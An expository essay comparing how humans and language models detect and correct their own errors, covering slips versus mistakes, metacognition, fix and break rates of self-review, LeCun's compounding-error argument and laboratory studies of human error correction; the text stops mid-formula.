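# Error detection and self-correction in humans and language models

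## The argument that people repair their errors and machines do not

Error detection means noticing that something is wrong, with or without knowing where. Self-correction means fixing one's own errors. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades by collecting slips of the tongue, testing memory and reviewing accident reports. More recently, researchers have begun to study them in language models, partly to make the models more reliable and partly because of a dispute over what the models' errors reveal. Critics take the errors as a sign that language models do not understand what they write about. Defenders answer that people make errors too, and the critics reply that people notice and repair their errors, while models do not.

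If that reply holds, error rate is a poor basis for comparing people with models. It would be better to compare how reliably, how quickly and with how much effort each recovers from its errors.

A language model is a program that estimates which token, a word or part of a word, comes next in a text. Given the text so far, w₁ … wₜ, it computes a probability P(wₜ₊₁ | w₁ … wₜ) for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers fit large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, to enormous quantities of human writing and then train them further to be useful in conversation. The text so far includes whatever the model has already written, so a wrong step becomes part of the input to every later step. One error can therefore lead to another, but the model can also retract an error in later text.

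A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well.

### How the exchange runs

The argument tends to begin with an error so odd that no competent person would make it. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) mentions chatbots telling people to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza. Proponents of the argument reason that anyone who understood food would not say such things, so the model does not understand food, however well it writes recipes.

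The usual answer is that this argument would also show that people lack understanding. People make errors at surprising rates on simple tasks, even ones they plainly understand. Raymond Panko, who studies human error, has collected dozens of studies that measure these rates. If an occasional wrong sum showed that someone did not understand addition, hardly anyone would understand it. The critic has in effect compared the model with an ideal calculator, and people fail that comparison too. This answer seems right against an argument based only on the existence or frequency of errors.

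Schneier and Sanders distinguish model errors from human errors by their pattern, not their frequency or severity. People's errors cluster at the edge of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, will do worse when tired, and will often answer "I don't know" to questions about calculus. A model's errors, they argue, fall almost anywhere. It might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it states errors as confidently as truths. A critic could argue that if errors turn up in the middle of what a model seems to know, perhaps the correct answers around them did not come from knowledge either.

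Schneier and Sanders give no measurements of how errors spread across topics, and they wrote in January 2025, several generations of models ago. The second International AI Safety Report, of February 2026, still described performance as "jagged", with leading systems failing at some seemingly simple tasks (quoted in the blog post *AI Safety*, 2026). The press release for the report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), adds that failures such as hallucinations (confident statements with no basis) have become less common.

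The oddity of machines' errors is not enough to support the argument, because people's errors can be just as odd. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, quotes William James on absent-minded people who went to the bedroom to dress for dinner but undressed and got into bed. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason describes a party trick in which someone is asked a series of questions whose answers are "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", and then asked for the name of the white of an egg. The vast majority reply "yolk". Nobody concludes from these errors that people don't know the difference between dinner and bedtime, or between the white and the yolk of an egg.

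Psychologists distinguish slips, in which a person has the right intention but carries it out wrongly, from mistakes, in which the person does what they intended but the plan or belief behind it is wrong. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while a junior doctor who leaves a dose unchanged for a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that the disease calls for a lower one, has made a mistake. Only the mistake reveals a gap in knowledge. A good way to tell the two apart is to see what happens when the person checks their work. The physician may spot the wrong figure at once, but rereading will not help the junior doctor, because he does not know the dose should be lower.

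This is why the point about repair is more than a debating move. People's readiness to say "sorry, I meant the white" is much of what entitles them to have their odd errors excused. If models never did anything of the kind, their errors would all look like mistakes. (The distinction carries over to models only roughly, since it is unclear what a model intends. The nearest thing to a slip is an unlucky draw, where the model gave most of the probability to the right token and the program happened to pick another. The nearest thing to a mistake is a wrong answer that the model itself rates as most probable.)

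### What noticing and repairing involve

To repair an error, an agent has to detect that something is wrong, localise the error by finding which step is wrong, and then correct it. It can fail at any of these stages. A bookkeeper whose columns do not balance has detected an error but may not yet know which entry is wrong. Researchers make the same distinctions for language models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a framework in which reasoning models judge whether a solution is correct, identify the steps that may be faulty and explain the error. A model that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at the others.

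The source of the information matters too. A bookkeeper might find the error by rereading her own entries. The equivalent in a model is intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises its answer without new information from outside. If the bookkeeper finds the error because the bank statement does not match her total, she has used external feedback, which can come from a tool, a test, another person or the world.

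Psychologists treat detecting and correcting one's own errors as part of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and using the results to control it. Many use the framework from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which divides thinking into two levels. Reading, remembering and calculating happen at the object level, while the meta level holds a running model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the meta level changing what the object level does. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) gives the example of a student preparing for an examination. She monitors when she senses that a definition has not stuck, and she exercises control when she goes back to it.

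Monitoring and control can exist separately. Control alone provides no information about how the work is going, and Nelson and Narens also sketch a mechanism that has this information but cannot act on it. "Models cannot correct themselves" could therefore mean that nothing in the model registers the error, or that something registers it but the output stays the same. These defects would call for different remedies.

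Nelson and Narens also report evidence that people misjudge their own learning. In one experiment, people were told to study each item until they were sure of getting every one right on a coming test, but they then recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens treat a statement of confidence as behaviour that an experimenter can compare with actual performance to learn where the statement is accurate and where it is distorted.

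### The reply at its strongest

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) gives the most uncompromising version of the critics' reply. It divides human judgment into seven stages, from taking in sensory and social information to weighing values, and argues that what language models do at each stage only superficially resembles what people do. At the sixth stage, metacognition, people register conflict, estimate their own confidence, go back to check facts and sometimes withhold judgment. Even young children can acknowledge that they do not know something. On this view, LLMs "lack metacognition entirely": a model has no mechanism for monitoring uncertainty or likely error, and its "I'm not sure" does not reflect any internal signal of confidence.

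They base this argument on how models generate text, which they describe as a random walk on a graph of tokens. The model draws true and false continuations from the same distribution, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes them. Larger models estimate the probabilities better, but estimating which text is likely does not check whether it is true. They conclude that people can refrain from judging, while a model must predict.

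Programs do draw tokens according to probabilities, but that does not support so strong a conclusion, because it leaves open what computation produces the probabilities. One could also describe a person at a keyboard as a source that gives each possible next word some probability, and that description would not show whether she was checking her work. A model can also produce tokens without giving a verdict, for example by answering "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues would say that such words are empty when a model produces them. One can test this by measuring whether the model produces them more often when it is wrong, much as Nelson and Narens proposed for people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves call for tests of when a system expresses uncertainty, asks for missing information or declines to answer.

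They make a further claim that is easier to defend. They concede that human judgment is "slow, imperfect, and biased", but say it gets continual corrective feedback from the world, other people and institutions. A person who has a false belief about a staircase, for example, will soon discover the error by using it. The human advantage would then lie partly outside the head, so the claim would still hold if models turned out to have some kind of internal monitor.

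### Three claims to keep apart

The reply that people repair their errors and models do not thus bundles together at least three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The boldest version of the argument is that models have no internal monitor. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make this claim, as does *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026), which contrasts models with people, who get by imperfectly on hesitation, doubt and accountability to others. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory, instead attributes the deficit to models' lack of any record of where and when they learned things, which leaves them unable to keep track of what they know and what they do not. If a model has no monitor, the revisions it makes without outside help should bear no relation to where its errors are. It would rewrite right answers as readily as wrong ones, and if experimenters inserted an error into its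 reasoning, only by luck would the error not carry through to the conclusion. Any dependable ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones would refute the claim as it stands, provided that the experimenters had ruled out shortcuts such as doubting every long question. According to Liu and colleagues, the evidence so far is mixed.

A more modest claim is that models can monitor their own work for errors, but less well than people can. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) takes this view, arguing that AI systems "particularly struggle with metacognition" and that improving it would make them more robust in new environments. If the claim is right, models should beat chance at spotting their own errors, do worse than people on the same tasks, fall further behind in unfamiliar situations, and improve with suitable training. A few examples of caught or missed errors cannot settle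 the matter. Testing the claim requires a direct comparison of people and models that accounts for first-pass accuracy, the share of answers that are right before any checking, because an agent that rarely errs may have only its hardest errors left to find. Findings about the models of 2024 also may not hold for those of 2026.

The remaining claim is that people get more correction from their surroundings than machines do. Schneier and Sanders note that casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they repeat a task for too long, that hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments after it, and that copyeditors, double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts catch other people's errors. These safeguards work because human errors take familiar forms, and Schneier and Sanders doubt that the same safeguards will work as well for models' errors. Surroundings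 can also prevent recovery. Norman describes an experimental text editor in which typing the word "edit" in the wrong mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage.

If surroundings explain why people repair more of their errors than models do, people working alone and without feedback should catch far fewer errors than people in an ordinary workplace, and models with tools, tests and reviewers should recover far better than models without them. Giving people and models the same feedback should close most of the gap. If it doesn't, the problem is that the model fails to notice the feedback or to act on it. One can accept that surroundings explain the difference and still reject the claim that models have no monitor, although Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept both. They regard tools and document retrieval as partial mitigations, because these may reduce errors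 but do not supply belief, understanding or accountability.

### From repair to understanding

Even if the critics were right about the facts, their conclusion about understanding would still need the premise that repair requires understanding. Very simple machines are a counterexample, because they can detect, locate and correct errors without understanding anything. In 1950 the mathematician Richard Hamming published a code that protects four bits of data with three check bits, at positions 1, 2 and 4 of a seven-bit word. The check bit at position 1 makes the sum of positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even. The one at position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the one at position 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. The data 1011 become 0110011. If noise flips the fifth bit, the receiver gets 0110111, in which the sums for the check bits at positions 1 and 4 are odd. Since 1 + 4 = 5, the receiver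 flips the fifth bit back.

Missing an error does not show a lack of understanding either, since people who understand a subject often miss errors in it. Reason holds in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that many errors escape both the person who makes them and everyone nearby, and that the best people can make the worst errors, partly because they are often supervising several things at once. If missing an error ruled out understanding, people would not qualify as understanding their own subjects, and the earlier objection about error rates would recur, applied to detecting errors instead of making them.

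Repair could still be evidence of understanding without being proof of it. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the repair is from an agent that understands than from one that does not. Hamming's code corrects a flipped bit equally well in either case, so that repair is not evidence of understanding. For human slips, Norman reasonably concludes that a person who starts a slip and catches it must have a monitoring mechanism separate from the one that selects and carries out the action. This is a good argument for a monitor but not for understanding, because a monitor can consist of just three sums, as it does in Hamming's code.

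Critics can make a better reply by restricting the premise to new kinds of error. If the fifth and sixth bits of Hamming's word are both flipped, the failed sums point to position 3, which was correct. The receiver then flips that bit too, leaving three wrong bits instead of two. Its rule handles one kind of error and can make others worse. A person who understands the message can notice that it makes no sense, guess the cause and think of a remedy for a fault that nobody had listed in advance. Repair without a fixed rule is much harder to explain unless the agent has some grasp of the subject.

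*Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (Bäckström and Gustafsson, 2017) shows that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle took a similar view in *The Concept of Mind*. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled seal does its tricks flawlessly, but nobody calls either intelligent for that. Ryle thought skilful people are "ready to detect and correct lapses". He counted localisation, working back from a faulty result to the error behind it, as one way of exercising the knowledge of how to tie a knot. He also thought that learning is becoming prepared for "variable calls within certain ranges". A child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them, because she should also be able to say how many toes there are in a room with six people in it.

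Critics who borrow from Ryle also take on commitments they may not want. On Bäckström and Gustafsson's reading, he denied that intelligence is an extra component added to behaviour that lacks it, so whether a model contains a separate monitor would not settle much. The variety of situations in which the model gets things right and corrects its errors would matter more. Even that might not have settled the question for Ryle, whom they do not regard as a behaviourist and who kept the word "intelligent" for persons responsible for what they do. With the phrase "within certain ranges", Ryle also concedes that human skill has limits. Errors can be more or less new, and one that is new to a novice may be routine for an expert.

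It is particularly hard to tell which errors are new to a language model. Human writing is full of corrections, and a model can learn from it where people tend to write "wait, that's wrong" without learning to check anything. A fairer test would use errors that experimenters have invented and that have no standard remedy, and people should take it too. If a model passed, the critics could grant that it has some understanding of the subject, or they could decide that their objection never really depended on repair. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are already close to the second position. They hold that the underlying fault persists even when a model's outputs are accurate and its confidence is well calibrated, and a good record of repairs would not by itself count against that view.

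## When recovery matters more than accuracy: a formal account

Checking can do harm as well as good. A student who reviews her exam may correct a wrong answer, but she may also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Whether the review helps depends on how often each happens and on how good her answers were before she started.

### One review

Let a be first-pass accuracy. The fix rate r is the share of wrong answers that a review turns into right ones, and the break rate b is the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones. After the review, the right answers are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

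new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

The change is therefore (1 − a)r − ab, and the review helps only if r(1 − a) is greater than ab.

Suppose someone gets 80 of 100 questions right and her review fixes 30% of the wrong answers, or 6. If she also breaks 5% of the right ones, she loses 4 and ends with 82. If she breaks 10%, she loses 8 and ends with 78. Now suppose someone else starts with 95 right and reviews with the same r = 30% and b = 5%. Because she has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break, on average she fixes 1.5 and breaks 4.75, and her accuracy falls to 91.75%.

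Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that at 75% accuracy, a review helps only if the fix rate is more than 3 times the break rate. At 95% accuracy, it has to be more than 19 times the break rate. Someone who is 95% accurate will therefore lose accuracy if she breaks more than about one in 19 of her right answers, even if she fixes every error.

This makes it easy to mistake a drop in accuracy for an inability to self-correct. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula under other names, calling 1 − b the "confidence level" and r the "critique score". The researchers asked eleven models a set of questions, then asked the same questions again. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the small open model Llama3-8B improved from 71.0% to 78.1%, while the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama3-8B corrected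 44.9% of its wrong answers, compared with 23.9% for GPT-4 Turbo, but it also changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 3.2%.

Swapping the starting points shows how much they matter. With Llama3-8B's rates, a model that began at 93.6% would fall to 88.7%, a bigger loss than GPT-4 Turbo's. With GPT-4 Turbo's rates, a model that began at 71% would rise to about 75.7%. Both ways of reviewing help at the lower accuracy and hurt at the higher one. (The swap is artificial, because the errors of a 93.6% model are probably harder to fix.)

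Yang and colleagues propose a single score, (new accuracy − a²)/(2a − 2a²), where 0.5 means no change. The score still depends on the starting accuracy, a, although it is meant to remove that influence. The same Llama3-8B rates give a score of 0.67 at a starting accuracy of 71% and 0.09 at 93.6%. Reporting r and b separately seems better.

Accuracy before and after review is not enough to work out how many errors a model fixed and how many right answers it broke. Reitich takes a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its work. It might have fixed none of its nine errors and broken eight right answers, or fixed all nine and broken seventeen. In the first case it would be useless as a reviewer, while in the second it would be excellent at finding errors but too quick to change right answers.

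### What the rates measure

An agent that checks nothing might discard a random share s of its answers and retry those questions from scratch, with the same chance of success as before. If the questions are equally hard, then r = sa and b = s(1 − a). These rates are exactly break-even, so the agent's accuracy stays the same on average however much it rewrites. A model with no internal monitor should behave roughly this way.

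An agent that does better than break-even has either aimed its revisions at its errors or made a better second attempt, perhaps by spending longer on it. Only the first is error detection. Blind redrawing can also produce gains if someone else marks the wrong answers. The right answers are then left unrevised, so b is zero, and any second draw that happens to be right counts as a gain. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) say in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that many reported gains from self-correction reflect such redrawing and not deliberate correction.

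*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the fix rate into two factors, the chance of detecting an error and the chance of then repairing it, which are multiplied together. It likewise splits the break rate into the chance of a false alarm and the chance that acting on it does damage. An agent with a fix rate of 30% may notice 90% of its errors but lack the knowledge to repair more than a third of those. Another agent with the same fix rate may monitor itself poorly, noticing only a third of its errors but repairing 90% of the ones it notices. Reason's junior doctor would gain little from a warning that something on the prescription is wrong unless it also gave him the right figure.

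An agent's r and b also depend on the task and on how the agent reviews its answers. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors instead of just asking again, its average fix rate over three tasks rose from 29% to 49%, but its break rate rose from 9% to 32%. The instruction mostly made the model more likely to change its answers. There should be fewer bad revisions when answers are easy to check, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the fewest on logic puzzles in which a model can test a proposed solution against each condition in turn. A statement such as "people fix more of their errors than models do" is therefore incomplete without the task and the way of reviewing.

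### Reviewing again and again

If r and b stay constant, repeated review moves accuracy towards r/(r + b), whatever the starting point. At that level, each round fixes as many answers as it breaks. Each round multiplies the gap between current accuracy and this limit by 1 − r − b, so with r = 30% and b = 5%, it closes 35% of the remaining gap.

| First-pass accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | After one review | After many reviews |
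|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 5% | 82% | 85.7% |
| 80% | 30% | 10% | 78% | 75% |
| 95% | 30% | 5% | 91.75% | 85.7% |

The agent that starts at 95% accuracy ends up no better than the one that starts at 80%, and would do best not to revise its answers.

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) points out that most answers will end up right if an agent is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to break a right one. But "most" only means more than half, so an agent that is already 95% accurate can meet this condition and still get worse. It improves only if repeated revision brings its accuracy to a limit above 95%.

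In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this account on eight models and eight sets of questions. They estimated the rates from a single review and predicted accuracy in the next few rounds. The predictions closely matched actual accuracy over five rounds. They also tried a perfect verifier that prevents the model from changing right answers, which makes b = 0. Accuracy after t rounds is then 1 − (1 − r)^t(1 − a), which approaches 100% as t grows. An agent that starts at 80% with r = 30% would reach 96.6% after five rounds. The formula makes a good verifier look extremely valuable, mostly because the verifier protects answers that were already right.

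In their experiments, each round began with only the latest answer, which helps keep the rates constant. The rates may change for a person who remembers what she has already checked. Constant rates are also doubtful when some errors are much easier to fix than others. Suppose that 50 out of 100 errors are careless and each review fixes 60% of those that remain, while the other 50 come from misunderstanding the problem and no review fixes them. The first review fixes 30 errors, but the second fixes only 12 of the remaining 70, so the fix rate drops from 30% to about 17%.

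A stronger agent may also have a lower fix rate than a weaker one because it makes fewer of the errors that are easy to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. In its data, calculation mistakes made up 62% of the errors of GPT-3.5, an older model, and 22% of those of a DeepSeek model, whose errors were more often in problem setup or logic.

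### Long tasks

Errors matter more when each step builds on the last. In 2023, neural network pioneer Yann LeCun argued that this dooms language models that write one token at a time. If each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, LeCun stated the independence assumption on his slide and wrote of the problem, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." He added in posts reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem.

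With e = 1%, the formula gives a 37% chance of success over 100 steps and about 0.004% over 1,000. But it treats every error as final. Suppose instead that the agent catches and repairs a share d of its errors before they do any damage. The residual error per step is then e(1 − d), and success becomes

(1 − e(1 − d))^n

Over the same 100 steps, an agent that catches half of its errors succeeds 61% of the time, and one that catches nine-tenths succeeds 90% of the time. If false alarms also lead the second agent to ruin one sound step in a thousand while trying to improve it, its success rate drops to 82%.

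This kind of repair slows the decay but doesn't stop it. Catching nine-tenths of errors lets the agent take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, so that chance falls to 37% again after 1,000 steps. To keep a 90% chance of success over 1,000 steps, the agent would have to catch 99% of errors. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a LessWrong post, makes the corresponding point about accuracy, that halving the error rate is an outstanding feat but only doubles the length of a coherent text.

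### Replies to LeCun

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. Whether real systems satisfy these assumptions is an empirical question.

The second assumption depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) holds that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself, which is literally true because the wrong tokens stay in the text. But a mathematician writing in ink cannot erase an error either, and she can still cross it out and continue. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as a success if it is acceptable within some tolerance, and a proof that includes a false start could meet that standard. LeCun's formula may still hold under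 this definition, but e should then include only the errors that the model never retracts, so it can't be measured by counting wrong tokens.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens differ in importance. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. If k of the n tokens are these key tokens, the probability of success is roughly (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k), where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the error rate on the rest, which approaches zero as context builds up. For 1,000 tokens, 90 of them key, the probability of success is 40% if only the key tokens have a 1% error rate, compared with 0.004% if all of them do.

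That changes the number a lot, but the decay is still exponential if key tokens remain 9% of the text as it grows. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that key tokens become rarer as texts get longer, or stop accumulating once the main decisions are made, which would make the decay slower. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single set of tasks.

If errors are not independent, the share of texts that come out right can be higher or lower. If errors cluster, so that 1% of texts go wrong at every step and the other 99% never do, the average error rate is still 1% but 99% of texts come out right. But an early error can also make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this with an error rate of q(1 + c)^(t − 1) at step t, where q is the rate on a clean start and c is the influence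 of earlier errors. If q and c are both 1%, the rate reaches about 2.7% by step 100. The paper offers this only as an intuition and does not fit the numbers to data.

One defence of LeCun's conclusion is that a model trained on finished human writing has seen few examples of how to continue from its own mistakes. A commenter on *Contra LeCun* argues that a long enough output takes the model far outside its training data, where it should not be expected to do well. *Contra LeCun* suggests that a huge collection of model errors and human corrections might fix this, but describes such a collection as unlikely ever to exist. It replies that the fault would lie in the data, not in writing one token at a time. Reinforcement learning has since weakened the objection, because it trains a model on text the model itself has written, including its errors, without anyone having to write the corrections.

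### When recovery is more than a lower error rate

In the formula for long tasks, catching half of one's errors has the same effect as making half as many. An agent with e = 1% that catches nine-tenths of its errors has the same residual error rate, and so the same chance of success, as an agent with e = 0.1% that catches none. This complicates comparing people and models by their ability to recover. If all that counts is the final outcome, recovery matters only because it lowers the residual error rate. The critics' reply that people repair their errors then amounts to the claim, which may be true, that people have a lower residual error rate than models.

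The two agents stop being equivalent once some errors are irreversible. Suppose the less accurate agent cannot undo a tenth of its errors, because it has already sent the payment or deleted the file. If it catches nine-tenths of the rest, its success rate over 100 steps falls from 90% to 83%. Even catching all the rest would only bring it back to 90%. To avoid irreversible errors, an agent needs to be accurate, or at least cautious enough to check before it acts.

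Repairs also take time. Over 100 steps, the agent with e = 1% makes about one error. If finding and redoing it takes 20 steps, repairs add about 18 steps on average, which the more accurate agent avoids. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) defines the value of a policy for revising answers as the share of answers it fixes, minus λ times the share it breaks, minus a penalty for the extra computation. The weight λ is how many times as bad it is to spoil a right answer as to leave a wrong one uncorrected. In the earlier example, the review that raised accuracy from 80% to 82% fixed 6 answers and broke 4, so it stops being worthwhile once λ reaches 1.5, even with no penalty for computation. (Zhang's own experiments use λ = 1 and no such penalty.) Preventing errors takes time too, so a writer who drafts quickly and edits afterwards may well finish sooner than one who weighs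 every sentence.

The best argument for recovery comes from unforeseen errors. On familiar work, both agents have a 90% chance of success over 100 steps. In an unfamiliar setting, a new hazard might add one percentage point to each agent's error rate. The accurate agent would then err on 1.1% of steps and catch none of its errors, so its chance of success would fall to 33%. The other agent would err on 2% of steps, but if it still caught nine-tenths of its errors, its chance of success would fall only to 82%.

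That depends on the checking being general, since a fixed rule like Hamming's would not help. If the new setting instead multiplied both error rates by the same factor, the agents would remain equal. The need for general checking gives experimenters another reason to test recovery on errors they invent themselves.

Finally, d varies across errors if the checker shares the author's blind spots. Suppose an author makes 100 errors, 20 of which come from a false belief. When she rereads her work, she catches none of those 20 but 90% of the others, so 28 errors remain after one review and about 21 after a second. A colleague who does not share the belief and catches 70% of all errors would leave 30 as the sole checker, slightly more than the author. But if he did the second review instead of her, only about 8 would remain, because he can catch the errors that come from her false belief.

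Much the same applies to having a model answer a question several times and taking the majority answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K from this method. It works when the samples contain different errors, but fails when the model lacks a fact and makes the same error in every sample. They concede that they cannot tell in advance which case applies.

### Rare failure against fast repair

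So far an error that the agent misses at first has been fatal. In many tasks one can get back on course late, and engineers have a standard measure for this. Availability is the share of time during which a system works:

availability = MTTF/(MTTF + MTTR)

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is how long the system runs on average before it fails, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it takes on average to repair. A server that fails every 1,000 hours and takes 10 hours to repair is available 99.0% of the time. One that fails every 100 hours but takes half an hour to repair is available 99.5% of the time, although it fails ten times as often. Availability depends only on the ratio of MTTR to MTTF, so halving MTTR raises it as much as doubling MTTF.

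For an agent that works in steps, let e be the chance of going off course at each step, and let q be the chance of getting back at each step spent off course. Then MTTF is 1/e, MTTR is 1/q, and availability is q/(q + e). This is the earlier limit r/(r + b), with q in place of r and e in place of b. With e = 1% and q = 10%, the agent is on course about 91% of the time, and that figure does not decline as the task gets longer. LeCun's formula is the special case in which q is zero. Catching a fixed share of errors immediately still leaves exponential decay, but later recovery can make the chance of being on course level off above zero.

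Whether availability is the right measure depends on how much harm an interruption does. If failures come at random, the first server has a 98% chance of running for a given 24 hours without failing, and the second has only a 79% chance. Someone browsing a shop's website would probably prefer the second, but a surgeon whose equipment depends on the server would want the first.

### What a fair comparison has to match

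The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), distinguishes what a system knows or can do from what it does on a particular test. A person who cannot read small print may still be able to read, and a machine may fail a test for equally irrelevant reasons. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. A low fix rate is therefore evidence that an agent is poor at repairing errors only if the agent had a proper chance to repair them.

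Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, come close to such a test. They gave people and five models the same questions and instructions, then showed them their own first answers and let them keep or change each one, with no new information. On 709 multiple-choice maths questions, the average person improved from 83.0% to 88.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 82.9% to 81.5%. Because the two started with nearly the same accuracy, first-pass accuracy cannot explain the difference. The result supports the critics, at least for models of that generation, and Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for two later models from the GPT-5 series.

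Their explanation is less convincing. They argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own answer, because this adds no outside information. But the people also improved without outside information, so the lack of it cannot explain the difference between the two groups. A maths question usually contains everything needed to answer it, and a second look helps by putting more work into what is already there.

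Identical instructions do not guarantee equal effort, so the time available has to match as well. There is no obvious way to convert a person's minutes into a model's tokens. One could instead measure how accuracy rises as the person gets more minutes and the model gets more tokens, and see whether either stops improving.

Tools and feedback are easier to equalise. If the people have calculators, colleagues and customer complaints, the models should have them too, or the people should do without. Besides matching the number of other checkers, researchers should measure how often each checker makes the same errors as the author, because a second copy of the same model probably shares more of the author's blind spots than a colleague with a different education does.

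A first attempt is harder to define. Suppose a person and a reasoning model both have a right first idea 70% of the time, and both reach 90% by checking. The person says her first idea aloud before checking it, while the model checks its first idea in a reasoning trace before it answers. An experimenter who looks only at stated answers will record a 20-point improvement for the person and none for the model. If he then asks the model to review its answers, the only errors left to find are ones it has already missed. Stav and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why asking the strongest model in their study to review its work added little. Looking only at stated answers can also understate how much people correct themselves, since they silently discard many wrong ideas before they speak.

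Cutting the trace short does not solve the problem alone. In one of Zhang's tests, the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus used up its fixed budget of thinking tokens before finishing its first attempt on 650 of 1,319 questions, so its "first answers" were often guesses from an interrupted draft. An experimenter could interrupt people similarly by setting a deadline, then give people and models the same opportunity to revise. Alternatively, the experimenter could let both check privately within the budget and compare only their final answers. This would measure the remaining error, but not how much error either had removed by repair.

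## Laboratory studies of how people catch their own errors

People catch their own errors most reliably when they know the right answer but respond too quickly. Psychologists provoke such errors with choice-reaction tasks, in which a person responds to each signal by pressing the correct one of several keys as fast as possible. The rule is simple, so most wrong presses come from moving too soon rather than from not knowing which key to press.

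### Fast corrections

Rabbitt (1966) timed errors and corrections in a task with four possible responses and in two tasks with ten. Both came 100 to 150 milliseconds sooner than equivalent correct responses. The speed of the corrections is more informative, because someone who started again from the signal would presumably need the usual time to respond. In related experiments, people received no indication that they had erred. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) concludes, as Rabbitt did, that people must have been monitoring their own responses.

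Reviewers disagree about how many errors Rabbitt's subjects corrected. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, put the rate at 100%, while Vidal and colleagues say only that people could correct most of their errors. Rabbitt's abstract for the four- and ten-choice tasks gives times but no correction rate. "Most" is the safer reading, and it applies to people who were told to correct their errors.

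Later experiments also found that people correct their errors quickly. In one by Marco-Pallarés and colleagues, which Vidal and colleagues describe, people took an average of 382 ms to respond correctly and 314 ms to make an error, but corrected an error 179 ms after making it. The muscles that press a key become active at least 70 ms before the key registers the press, so the correction was under way within about 110 ms of the error, and the person must have detected the error before that.

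Electrodes on the scalp record a brief negative swing in voltage, called the error-related negativity, that peaks 50 to 100 ms after a wrong response, according to Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020) in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*. It begins slightly before the key registers the press, so the brain is already reacting to the error while the finger is completing it. A similar but smaller swing follows correct responses, so the signal is not specific to errors.

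People sometimes stop an error before it becomes a button press. Vidal and colleagues show muscle recordings from a person choosing between two buttons. The muscle of the wrong thumb gives a tiny burst of activity before the correct thumb presses, which they call a partial error. An experimenter who recorded only the button presses would count a correct response and miss the correction.

### How a second look can help without new information

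Rabbitt compared a decision to a committee that sometimes announces its result before all the votes are in. When the late votes arrive, the mistake becomes apparent. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, relate this idea to the drift-diffusion model, in which a person keeps a running total v of the evidence for one answer against the other. The total starts at zero, and in each short interval dt it changes by

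dv = δ dt + c dW

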